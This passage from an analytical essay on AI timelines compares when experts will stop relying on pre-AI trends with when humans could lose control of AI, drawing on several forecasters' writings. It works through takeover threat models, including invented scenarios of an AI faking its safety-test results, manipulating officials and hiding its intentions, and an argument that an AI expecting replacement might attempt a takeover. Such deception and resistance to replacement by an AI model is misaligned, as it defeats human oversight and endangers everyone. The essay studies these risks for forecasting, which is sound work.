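Other forecasters revised their forecasts in the same weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), covers new forecasts from the AI Futures Project and from Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but complained that many people were only now responding to evidence they should have acted on months earlier. He put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below one half and warned against any plan that would fail if such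 automation came later.

These changes matter less for the recognition point than they appear to. Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), separates the claim that AI will soon improve itself from the claims that this will quickly produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Patel's new dates concern the first two of these claims. A hospital administrator could accept both and still expect the hospital to take ten years to change, because its last change took that long.

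### A later date with the same upheaval

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has longer timelines than Patel. In November 2026 Patel hosted a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed most about whether better AI could make, say, ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed stock of chips and data more efficiently. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent.

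Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. If that is right, a 22-year-old starting work now has an even chance of seeing machines take over all human work by age 36. Erdil counts as a sceptic only by the shifting standard Toner described. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that civilisation needs a plan on either set of odds.

The repaired definition in the previous section might still class a forecaster like Erdil as relying on the past, because it covers only the next ten years. A forecaster whose median for full automation is 14 years away could easily give ordinary growth until 2036 a 40 percent chance, well above the 10 percent limit. That result is fair if the recognition point is supposed to mark a loss of confidence in old patterns for the *near* future, but the definition would be a bad test of whether the forecaster expects AI to transform society.

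### Disagreeing about history

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how to read the history of technology. They find that the two camps, which they call "transformationalists" and "skeptics", disagree over three questions that evidence can't settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead anyone should forecast, and whether innovation will keep accelerating, continue steadily or stall.

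Both camps have extrapolated badly. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams applied the doubling rate of coal extraction to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who thinks competitive growth always levels off, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at about 72 percent, but internet use in the United States has passed 90 percent.

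The difficulty is partly mathematical. An exponential curve and an S-curve can look the same for a long time. Take an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 and the exponential that it follows at the start:

| Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |

At the top of the table, the curves are too close to tell apart with ordinary measurement error. Kurzweil says that he and Modis simply disagree about when the curves will level off. They must base their choice on something other than the measurements, such as a view about which earlier technology AI most resembles.

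Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts that run to the middle of the century. But they wrote in January 2025, and the following two years fit poorly with the stronger version of their claim. A few months of mathematical results moved Patel's forecast by years, which wouldn't have happened if the disagreement were only about history. Patel also needed an analogy, however, that AI research will go the way mathematics went. Narayanan prefers the analogy with software engineering, which is also a recent precedent but points in the opposite direction.

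### Which beliefs a survey can detect

Surveys of experts can give a date for AGI without showing which history the experts relied on. Fisher and Severini cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which avoided Kurzweil's arguments and took its dates from surveys. In the more recent of the surveys they criticise, only 31 percent of those asked replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. People who answer a questionnaire about when AGI will arrive are also more likely to think AGI is worth discussing. Such a survey can't show how many significant observers share its respondents' expectations.

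A survey's wording matters as much as its sample. The question "Will AI have a major effect on society?" doesn't distinguish Caplan's view from Kokotajlo's. "When will AI be able to do every job?" distinguishes them better, but a respondent could say 2030 and still expect employers to take 20 years to use it. To detect the belief that matters for the recognition point, researchers would have to ask whether people still use data from before AI to predict growth next year or employment in 2036.

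The positions above fit the three beliefs roughly as follows:

| | AI is important | AI will transform society | Pre-AI patterns no longer apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| deBoer | Yes | No | No |
| Caplan | Yes | Over decades | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | Over decades | No, unless there is a discontinuity |
| Erdil | Yes | Yes | Probably not yet, but perhaps within 15 years |
| Patel | Yes | Yes | Already doubtful for AI research |
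| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes, probably within a few years | Probably not for much longer |

Even deBoer expects AI to have "meaningful consequences" and to improve people's lives. If "no significant deniers" means only that no one worth heeding thinks AI is trivial, the condition is nearly met. It clearly isn't met for the next belief, that something enormous is coming soon. DeBoer and Hanson both doubt this, so anyone who respects either of them must count at least one significant denier.

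Read strictly, the wording about the past lets a single economist who still relies on it prevent the recognition point from being reached, and many economists do. The repaired definition is looser, but a panel that included economists and people like Narayanan would still fall far short of meeting it. A forecaster could try to avoid this by respecting only people who expect superintelligence soon. Suppose they all give it a 70 percent chance by the end of 2029. If they think growth would stay in its old range in half of the remaining cases, they give ordinary growth a 15 percent chance, and the repaired definition requires less than 10 percent. So even a panel of people who are all more confident than Kokotajlo's "more than 50 percent" might not have reached the recognition point.

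## Which of the two points comes first

So many respected people rely on pre-AI patterns that the recognition point is probably years away, and people could lose control of AI before then. The person who proposed the recognition point in a forum reply wrote that the point of no return could pass decades before most people saw it, but gave no argument for such a long delay. The recognition point could also come first, and either event might never happen.

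The table gives an invented story for each possibility.

| Order | Story | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| No return first | In 2032 an AI secretly gains control of its developer's computers and persuades officials that it passed its safety tests. Growth stays at 3 percent until 2036, and economists notice nothing before then. | AI can take control without first transforming the economy, and outsiders can't tell. |
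| Recognition first | By 2035 AI does most office work, growth has reached 12 percent, and hardly any respected economist uses the old data. Governments can still shut down any data centre, but lose that ability in 2048. | Weaker AI spreads widely before anyone builds AI strong enough to take control. |
| Both at once | During 2038 one new system takes over most jobs, the power grid and military planning. | The same abilities transform the economy and end human control, after equally short delays. |
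| Recognition only | AI transforms the economy by 2040, and people keep the ability to correct or stop it. | Ways of controlling AI keep up with its abilities for good. |
| No return only | An AI releases a virus that kills everyone in 2033, when most economists still expect ordinary growth. | The catastrophe leaves nobody time to change their forecasts. |

Which point comes first depends partly on how strictly one defines recognition. Under the reply's wording, a single holdout can delay recognition, so if people lose control at all, they will very likely lose it before recognition occurs. The repaired definition leaves the order more open because it requires recognition by only 90 percent of a panel.

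### Why control could go before growth changes

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes the most detailed case for an early loss of control. Kokotajlo objected to using growth in world output to predict when powerful AI will arrive or to measure how suddenly it will arrive. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubles in a single year.

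Kokotajlo's argument starts from the claim that faster growth would be an effect of better AI. He considered other causes, such as fusion power and space mining, but thought them unlikely to speed up the world economy within 20 years. The point of no return would also be an effect of better AI. Each event therefore has its own set of abilities that AI must gain first, and its own delay after that:

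*date of no return* = *date AI gains the abilities that can end human influence* + *delay*

*date of faster growth* = *date AI gains the abilities that can speed up the economy* + *delay*

The two dates will be close together only if the abilities arrive together and the delays are similar, or if the differences happen to cancel out. Kokotajlo thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects this. He seems right, but we can't infer from uncertainty about the dates which comes first. If each event were equally likely to fall in any of ten years, independently of the other, there would be a 10 percent chance that they fell in the same year, and each would have a 45 percent chance of coming in an earlier year than the other.

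Kokotajlo therefore gives several reasons to think that the abilities for taking control will come sooner or work faster. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is much too expensive to replace accountants, but a single copy might be enough to direct a political faction from behind the scenes. Accelerating the world economy also takes time, because companies have to design products, test them and build factories, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments might also keep AI out of the economy, either by hoarding it during a cold war or by regulating it until it is powerful enough to get around the regulations.

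Kokotajlo argues that an AI could win without conquering anyone, by making sure that people in power ignore its opponents, since delay would then help it. If the method its developers used to make it safe had failed, the AI would only have to support the high-status people who were already saying that the method worked. In 2020 he described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. That part of the argument is now out of date, because limits on AI have become a subject of national politics and an AI would have many more people to win over.

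In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and, with a leading company, builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour. It persuades officials that its safeguards are adequate, and the point of no return passes soon afterwards. The economy barely changes at first, because hardly any job is worth $10,000 an hour.

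Kokotajlo warned that none of this was conclusive, and that the point of no return could come when growth accelerates or years later. He was more confident in a later review of the post, where he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first and that most of the risk from AI lies in cases where it does.

### What the objections leave standing

Kokotajlo argues that AI might be able to take over the world before it accelerates the whole economy, even though there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world. He reasons that one useful ability isn't enough to accelerate the whole economy. AI might have to automate, say, 30 percent of human tasks, and by then it might well have automated enough of the dangerous ones too.

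The answer depends on how many kinds of task would let an AI end human control. As a toy example, suppose there are ten kinds of task, AI masters them in random order, and growth accelerates once it has mastered three. If political persuasion is the only kind that could end human control, there is a 30 percent chance that AI will have mastered it by the time growth accelerates. If any one of three kinds would be enough, the chance is 71 percent. But assuming a random order favours Kokotajlo's view, because the abilities needed to outmanoeuvre governments are probably harder to master than average, and people would be trying to stop an AI from using them.

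Kokotajlo reports that Christiano read the argument and still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano thought AI would greatly shorten product development, so companies could deploy a new system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better system existed. In a comment on the post, however, Matthew Barnett wrote that a new general-purpose technology raises productivity late, as electricity did in factories, and may even reduce output at first, while firms pay to reorganise. If AI follows that pattern, growth could be falling when people lose control.

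Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this, even though world output was apparently still growing at about its old rate. On this reading, the rest of the world passed a point of no return before the Industrial Revolution began.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputed the data. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate was unusually fast. If the world had sustained it for the 6,000 years before 1000 AD, its population would have grown about 4,000-fold, while typical estimates of the actual growth are nearer 50-fold. The commenter compared the period to American output doubling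 in 15 years and then again in 7, with the world getting visibly strange during the second doubling. Kokotajlo replied that he had picked 1700 because it was the first date when an observer could have noticed the change, but he conceded that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

The argument also has a gap, because respected people could stop relying on the past long before growth accelerates. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, weaker AI systems have become incredibly profitable, there have been plenty of small disasters, and everyone is "already freaking out about AI" before anyone builds a system strong enough to take control. Growth is still around 3 percent when the point of no return passes, and only later jumps to 300 percent. A panel of experts in that world might have stopped relying on pre-AI patterns years before control was lost, so the recognition point could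 still come first even if Kokotajlo is right about growth.

His example of Mexico shows the same thing. In 1521, the people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, knew without figures for world output that their past was no longer a guide to their future.

### Losing control while life seems to improve

People might notice a loss of control too late because nothing looks like one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers receive about 60 percent of American output, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI does the work, companies no longer need employees, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

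People might stay rich during this process, through shares or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Growth would look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not manage to notice the process and coordinate to stop it. For example, citizens could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

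Economists are unlikely to overlook this, though. If most adults stopped working, employment would fall below its old range, and a panel could meet the repaired definition while people still had considerable influence. People would be more likely to see the enormous change and wrongly think it was going well. The story therefore fits "recognition first" better than it seems to, but recognizing the change wouldn't alert anyone to the danger.

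*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a slower version that unfolds over about thirty years. Elections continue, and representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. Politicians deal with visible emergencies, such as an industry collapsing, but overlook the gradual loss of people's economic role. If growth also stayed near 3 percent, the point of no return could pass without the recognition point ever arriving.

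Even historians might not agree on the order, because low human influence marks a point of no return only if it never recovers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which rates human influence from 0 to 1, sets the same condition for permanent disempowerment. Suppose influence falls to 0.1 in 2040, respected observers stop relying on the past in 2050, and the last serious attempt to restore human control fails in 2070. One historian could say that control was already beyond recovery in 2040, and another that it was recoverable until 2070, so they would disagree about which point came first.

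Christiano gave a different reason to expect late recognition. He wrote in 2022 that catastrophically risky AI could plausibly exist soon, and that there probably wouldn't be a strong consensus about this until such systems already posed a meaningful existential risk each year. This is compatible with his view that growth will accelerate first, since people who agree that AI is making them rich can still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

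The chance that a late consensus comes too late depends on the yearly risk of losing control. If AI had a 3 percent chance each year of ending human control, and consensus took ten years to form, the chance of losing control first would be 26 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). At 10 percent a year, it would be 65 percent. Christiano's claim therefore makes it a serious possibility that the point of no return comes first, but doesn't make that the more likely order.

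### Why people might see it coming

Slow diffusion would make early recognition more likely. Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* discusses Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can fix it. Collecting those failures takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sums up the consequence: each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

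If that is true, people will have lived with several generations of weaker AI, and seen it change their offices, hospitals and schools, before anyone can build an AI strong enough to take control. But AI can practise some skills, such as programming, entirely on a computer, and Second Thoughts reports the suggestion that a system superb at these might develop general abilities that carry over to everything else. So the argument works only if the skills needed to take control require practice in the real world. Persuasion may not require it, since chatbots already practise persuasion on millions of people.

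Physical requirements could also delay the loss of control. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems connected to enough factories, mines and robots to need nothing more from people. She thinks this is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. If AI can't eliminate people until it can run power stations without them, someone has to build an enormous number of robots first, and economists would notice. But if an AI already controlled a government, it could order people to build the robots.

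**Accidents.** People might also recognise the change because something goes badly wrong. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines a "warning shot" as an AI disaster or near-disaster that makes people as worried about AI safety as they were about terrorism after 9/11 or COVID in March 2020. He gives a 50 percent chance that one happens before his version of the point of no return, when people could no longer stop a hostile AI.

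Alexander's case for a warning shot is that AI systems may become clever enough to do something horrible before they become sensible enough to wait for a good opportunity. Even a rational AI might not wait, because developers regularly replace their models. An AI that expects to be switched off next year gains nothing by waiting and might gamble on a plan that will probably fail. He adds that many human terrorists attack with no hope of success.

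But people will probably be slow to give an unreliable system control of anything important, so the systems most likely to misbehave could do little damage. Superintelligence may also arrive in a laboratory before AI runs important systems elsewhere, and it would presumably be smart enough to hide its intentions. If the only accidents are small, such as a car crash, companies and journalists can dismiss them as ordinary bugs.

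The argument about replacement is the strongest of these, but it gives more reason to expect attempts than public alarm. A failed attempt inside a company would frighten the public only if the company noticed it and told them. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that when people no longer trust the same experts or sources, they can explain away a disaster that might once have united a country.

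A warning shot can also happen without recognition. After 9/11, Americans were terrified of terrorism but still forecast birth rates and house prices from old data. So Alexander's 50 percent chance of a warning shot isn't his chance that recognition comes first. Suppose, hypothetically, that a panel would abandon pre-AI patterns before the point of no return in 40 percent of cases with a warning shot and 20 percent of cases without one. Recognition would then come first 30 percent of the time.

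Governments might act before anyone has given up on the past. Researchers in AI governance have a separate concept for this, the "risk awareness moment". This is the time after which the relevant audience is so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, "though not inevitable". Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities introduced the concept in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, which he wrote soon after the release of GPT-4.

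Who needs to be worried depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might require only their leaders to be worried, while national regulation requires officials and perhaps the public to be. The worry can come from a disaster, a book or a gradual change of opinion. Different audiences may therefore become worried years apart, and some may never do so because AI advances too quickly for them to change their minds.

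Guest also explains why the moment might come very late. People are likely to become alarmed when AI causes a serious catastrophe or obviously becomes very powerful. By then, AI may be close to being able to cause a much worse catastrophe, which would leave little time for new laws or treaties. Some people who understand the danger will also see the benefits, and someone who hopes that AI will greatly extend their life may prefer to take the risk. Even if countries all want to slow down, they might not trust each other enough to do it.

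Public statements can also hide how worried people already are. *Best practices already exist*, on the work of AI governance, describes about ten civil society organisations that privately believed in existential risk but co-signed a document that mentioned no risks. A panel that answered anonymously might show recognition much earlier than one whose members had to defend their answers in public.

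### The view from inside AI companies

The people who build AI may date the change very differently from everyone else. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI became able to do all the intellectual work of their scientists in 2028.

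| View | Inside AI companies | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI automates AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months | Physical technology hardly changes in those months, then advances by centuries in months, weeks or days |
| Slow takeoff | AI still improves itself at an accelerating rate, but people or machines must also build chips and factories | Physical technology visibly speeds up before AI can do all of a scientist's intellectual work, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years |
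| No takeoff | AI automates scientific research | Research goes modestly faster, or just keeps up its old pace |

Cotra notes that under the fast view, a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. An AI researcher would see this progress for years, while a battery engineer would see nothing unusual until batteries that should have taken a century to invent suddenly appeared.

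The choice of which observers count as significant could reverse the order of the two points, even if the events stay the same. Suppose researchers at AI companies give up on pre-AI patterns in March 2028, people lose control of AI in September, and physical technology takes off in January 2029. Suppose also that economists and engineers in other industries don't give up on those patterns until that takeoff or later. A forecaster who counts AI researchers would put the point when nobody relies on the past six months before the point of no return, while one who counts only the economists and engineers would put it at least four months after.

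Insiders may not help by announcing what they have seen. Cotra suspects that many people who don't worry about existential risk already expect AGI soon, but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Cotra called for early warning systems and for rules requiring AI companies to be more transparent. If outsiders could see how much AI was speeding up research inside companies, some might stop waiting for evidence from factories.

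Under the slow view, insiders and outsiders would probably recognise the change at closer dates, because physical technology would already be speeding up. In Alexander's most likely scenario, events fall even closer together. He imagines AGI in 2031, more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, and superintelligence at about the same time. Growth then becomes extremely fast in the late 2030s and early 2040s, and the point of no return comes "sometime around then". These dates are loose enough that either point could come first.

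### How recognition moves the deadline

The dates also affect each other, because people who see a huge change coming will try to do something about it. Alexander gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. One reason is that a warning shot, or a growing sense that AI is becoming too powerful too quickly, could change what governments want. He thinks such a pause could give people 20 to 50 more years.

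Recognition could also bring the point of no return closer. A government that concludes that AI will determine who rules the world might remove every restriction on its own developers. Alexander worries that countries losing the race might attack the likely winners with nuclear weapons. Kulveit and colleagues say that if people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it and firms will invest in AI instead, which speeds up the takeover and leaves fewer people able to do the job.

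Suppose people would lose control in 2040 if nobody reacted, but respected observers stop relying on the past in 2035. A pause that adds 20 years would move the point of no return to 2060, and a race that removes three would move it to 2037. If the observers stopped relying on the past only in 2042, the point of no return would already have passed, and neither reaction could move it. Partial recognition can matter too, because a pause requires officials to be frightened but doesn't require observers to abandon all the old data.

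In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička criticizes gradual scenarios partly because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that slows it down. He compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. His term "social singularity" means an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation that superhuman AI is close, whether or not it is. The comparison is a good reason to distrust any forecast in which people watch their power disappear for thirty years and do nothing, but it doesn't show whether their reaction would help.

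A successful reaction could undo recognition. If governments paused AI in 2035 and growth stayed at 3 percent, economists would reasonably go back to using the old data. The repaired definition requires the consensus to last five years, so the recognition point might never arrive if enough people see it coming and act.

Loss of control could also delay recognition, perhaps forever. An AI that has already escaped human control may benefit from keeping people calm, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of an AI that supports its own defenders. Because each date can affect the other, it is a mistake to forecast them separately and subtract one from the other.

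### What evidence would favour each order

Some of the relevant evidence could appear well before either point.

| Observation | Order it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes much better at persuasion and strategy than at ordinary paid work | No return first | It could win political control before it changed the economy |
| Companies or governments use their best systems for years without releasing them | No return first | Outsiders would have little to observe |
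| Each new generation of AI needs years of practice with real customers | Recognition first | People would see the weaker generations spread |
| AI causes serious accidents, investigators trace them to what the system was trying to do, and the public believes them | Recognition first | People would have a warning that was hard to dismiss |
| AI abilities, robot production and growth all accelerate in the same year | Both at once | The delays would be short and similar |
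| Growth leaves its old range, and operators regularly prove that they can shut down or correct the strongest systems | Recognition only | The economy would have changed without people losing control |
| Institutions stop being able to overrule AI while growth and employment stay ordinary | No return only | Influence would disappear without an obvious economic change |

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, a user named Ofer suggested another test, which he called foreseeability. The test is whether anyone builds an AI with some transformative ability when most influential people think such an AI is very unlikely to exist within a year. Researchers could run this test on smaller advances by asking officials and economists each January what AI won't be able to do by December. If AI keeps doing those things, there is less reason to expect these people to recognise the larger change in time.

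Ordinary economic growth is nearly useless for determining which point comes first, though people often cite it as evidence that nothing much is happening. Growth of 3 percent in 2030 would be consistent with AI spreading slowly and people having decades to respond, but also with Kokotajlo's scenario of the $10,000-an-hour system, in which people had already lost control.

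## How the choice of definition moves the predicted date

Changing the definition can move a predicted date by a few months or by decades. This effect is easiest to measure within one person's forecasts, because two people who give different dates may simply disagree about AI. Scott Alexander's list from June 2026 is useful here because it gives numerical forecasts for several milestones.

### One forecaster, five milestones

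In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge work jobs. He gives a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. For four later events, he estimates only how long after AGI each will come.

| Event | 25% chance that the gap is under | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
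| AI actually does half of all knowledge work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No figure |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year, if it had its own laboratories and factories | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Point of no return, when people could no longer stop a hostile AI | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The gap in the second row, which Alexander calls the diffusion gap, is the closest item on his list to a forecast of the recognition point. If AI did half of all knowledge work, few economists would still use 2010s figures to predict office employment.

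It is only a rough stand-in, though, because the diffusion gap ends when employers have changed what they do, while the recognition point depends on what respected people believe. Those people might abandon the old data years earlier, after watching AI improve, or keep using it for years afterwards. Knowledge work also excludes most of what builders, nurses and farmers do, and their wages might follow the old patterns for much longer. Alexander gives no 75 percent figure because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

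He bases his ten-year median mainly on the personal computer. About 20 years passed between when PCs became invaluable for most jobs and when most jobs used them. AI has spread faster so far, and AGI could do much of the work of installing itself, such as connecting to a company's systems and training the staff. Almost all of the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years comes from regulation, though he points out that regulation delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

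Alexander had less evidence for his estimate of the point of no return. He thinks it probably requires superhuman AI that has also spread widely, and he calls his estimate a "hand-wavey" attempt to combine the other estimates.

### Adding a gap to a date

The median date for the point of no return usually differs from the sum of the median date for AGI and the median gap, which here is 2034 + 10 = 2044.

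To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2034 or 2045, that the gap is equally likely to last 3, 10 or 50 years, and that neither affects the other. There are then nine equally likely dates for the point of no return:

| | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2034 | AGI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 3 years | 2030 | 2037 | 2048 |
| Gap of 10 years | 2037 | 2044 | 2055 |
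| Gap of 50 years | 2077 | 2084 | 2095 |

In order, the dates are 2030, 2037, 2037, 2044, 2048, 2055, 2077, 2084 and 2095. The middle date is 2048, four years later than the sum of the medians.

The extra years come from the cases in which AGI arrives early but the gap is long, or AGI arrives late but the gap is short. If AGI arrives 7 years before its median and the gap is 40 years longer than its median, the point of no return comes in 2077, 33 years after 2044. If AGI arrives 11 years late and the gap is 7 years short, it comes in 2048. Both dates fall after 2044 because the delay in each case is longer than the time saved. So only three of the nine dates come before 2044, while five come after it.

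Averages add, so the average of the three AGI dates, a little after 2035, plus the average gap of 21 years gives the average of the nine totals, 2056. But 2056 would be a poor summary of the forecast because the three 50-year gaps pull it so far from the rest.

The result also depends on the assumption that the date and the gap are independent. Fast recursive self-improvement would probably bring AGI sooner and shorten the gap that follows, so early dates may go with short gaps. If 2027 always goes with a gap of 3 years, 2034 with 10 and 2045 with 50, the only possible totals are 2030, 2044 and 2095. The median total is then 2044, which equals the median date plus the median gap, because later dates always go with longer gaps.

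One could also argue for the opposite pairing. An AGI built in 2027 would arrive before most companies had reorganised or anyone had built many robots, so it might take decades to gain much power. By 2045, both might already be in place. If 2027 is paired with 50 years and 2045 with 3, the totals are 2077, 2044 and 2048, and the median is again 2048.

The same method, with independent dates and gaps, gives a median for each of Alexander's milestones:

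| Milestone | Sum of the medians | Median of the nine totals |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (no gap to add) | 2034 | 2034 |
| Smarter than the top geniuses | 2038 | 2038 |
| Half of knowledge work | 2044 | 2044 to 2048 |
| A century of technology in a year | 2044 | 2047 |
| Point of no return | 2044 | 2048 |

The diffusion gap has no third value, but the median falls between 2044 and 2048 for any value above ten years.

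On these numbers, choosing between the point of no return and the stand-in for recognition moves the date by four years at most. Replacing AGI with either of them moves it by 10 to 14 years. Alexander could give the two events similar medians and still expect them to happen far apart. In one future, AI might take over half of knowledge work within 3 years of AGI but leave people in control for another 50. In another, the order might be reversed.

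Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI arriving in 2031 and the point of no return around 2040. That is several years before either version of the median, because a scenario built from the most likely outcome at each step leaves out the long delays. If someone asked Alexander for his AI timeline, he could truthfully answer 2031, 2034, "around 2040" or, by the method above, 2048.

The nine totals are an illustration, and Alexander might not accept 2048 as his forecast. Using three values for each quantity leaves out possibilities such as AGI taking until 2080. He also wrote that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, which has since moved its dates years earlier. If he now expected AGI five years sooner but kept the same gaps between milestones, every total would be five years earlier.

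### What two forums expected

Groups of forecasters also give different dates for different milestones. Around the end of 2025, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, ran three polls. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* asked for the median year in which AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks of human experts, the singularity would occur, and the world would "get crazy". The organiser later set the first and last of these results in the table beside figures from a 2023 survey on LessWrong:

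| Milestone | EA Forum median | LessWrong median |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2035 | 2030 |
| The world gets "crazy" | 2035 | No matching question |
| Singularity | 2038.5 | 2040 |

The half-year is an artefact of the poll's 21 options, which included 2037 and 2040 but nothing in between. The median fell halfway between those two. The organiser estimated that the AGI median would have been about 2034 if voters could have picked any year.

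The singularity question is the closer of the two to the recognition point, because one of the meanings offered for the singularity was a time beyond which people can't predict. Another was explosive economic growth, and one commenter defined the singularity as physical resources doubling at least once a year. That commenter expected this to come years after AGI, because someone would first have to solve robotics or learn to build things molecule by molecule.

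The definition of "crazy" was even looser, because voters could choose their own. Suggestions included unemployment above 20 percent in most countries, economic growth above 10 percent a year, widespread political unrest, or AI disrupting the voter's own plans. The first would be a global depression, while a single lost job could satisfy the last. The organiser expected the world to get crazy six years before AGI, partly because modelling by the research group Epoch had world growth reaching 10 percent before 2029.

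The polls also show why subtracting one median from another can mislead. By the medians, the voters expected craziness about a year after AGI. When the organiser matched each person's two answers, the gap was about three years. A small invented example shows how this can happen:

| Voter | AGI | "Crazy" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years after |
| Ben | 2035 | 2038 | 3 years after |
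| Cleo | 2040 | 2030 | 10 years before |

Two of the three voters expect craziness three years after AGI, but the group's median date for craziness, 2033, is two years before its median date for AGI, 2035. A pollster who wants to know the gap should therefore ask each person for it directly.

LessWrong users expected AGI five years earlier than EA Forum users did, but they expected the singularity a year and a half later. They put ten years between the two events, while EA Forum users put three and a half. The two polls also surveyed different people in different years. The organiser of the EA Forum poll suspected that forum users who worked on AI were more likely to vote and expected AGI sooner, so the poll may not represent the forum. Comparing milestones within one group is therefore safer than comparing the two forums.

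### Milestones inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project publishes dates for several milestones that all concern what AI can do. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
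|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by 5 months in the first column, about 2 years in the second and 40 years in the third. They agree that the Automated Coder could come very soon, but Lifland allows for much longer delays. How closely they seem to agree therefore depends on which column you quote.

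The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company has reached it when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that this would probably happen during 2027. They gave TED-AI, which beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

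Lifland's forecasts were 2030 for an AI that replaces programmers and 2027 for one that replaces researchers, but he changed his mind between the two. His median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was also about 2030 until METR published its study of Anthropic. Listed together, the two dates make little sense as a sequence, since AI research involves a lot of programming.

METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that speedup by November below 4 percent. Most of their simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a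 median of February 2027.

They may have relied too heavily on one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. If both measurements are right, something about Anthropic's research explains the difference, and the acceleration may not happen everywhere. But a single company with a large enough lead would determine the date of the *first* Superhuman AI Researcher.

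### When the exact threshold hardly matters

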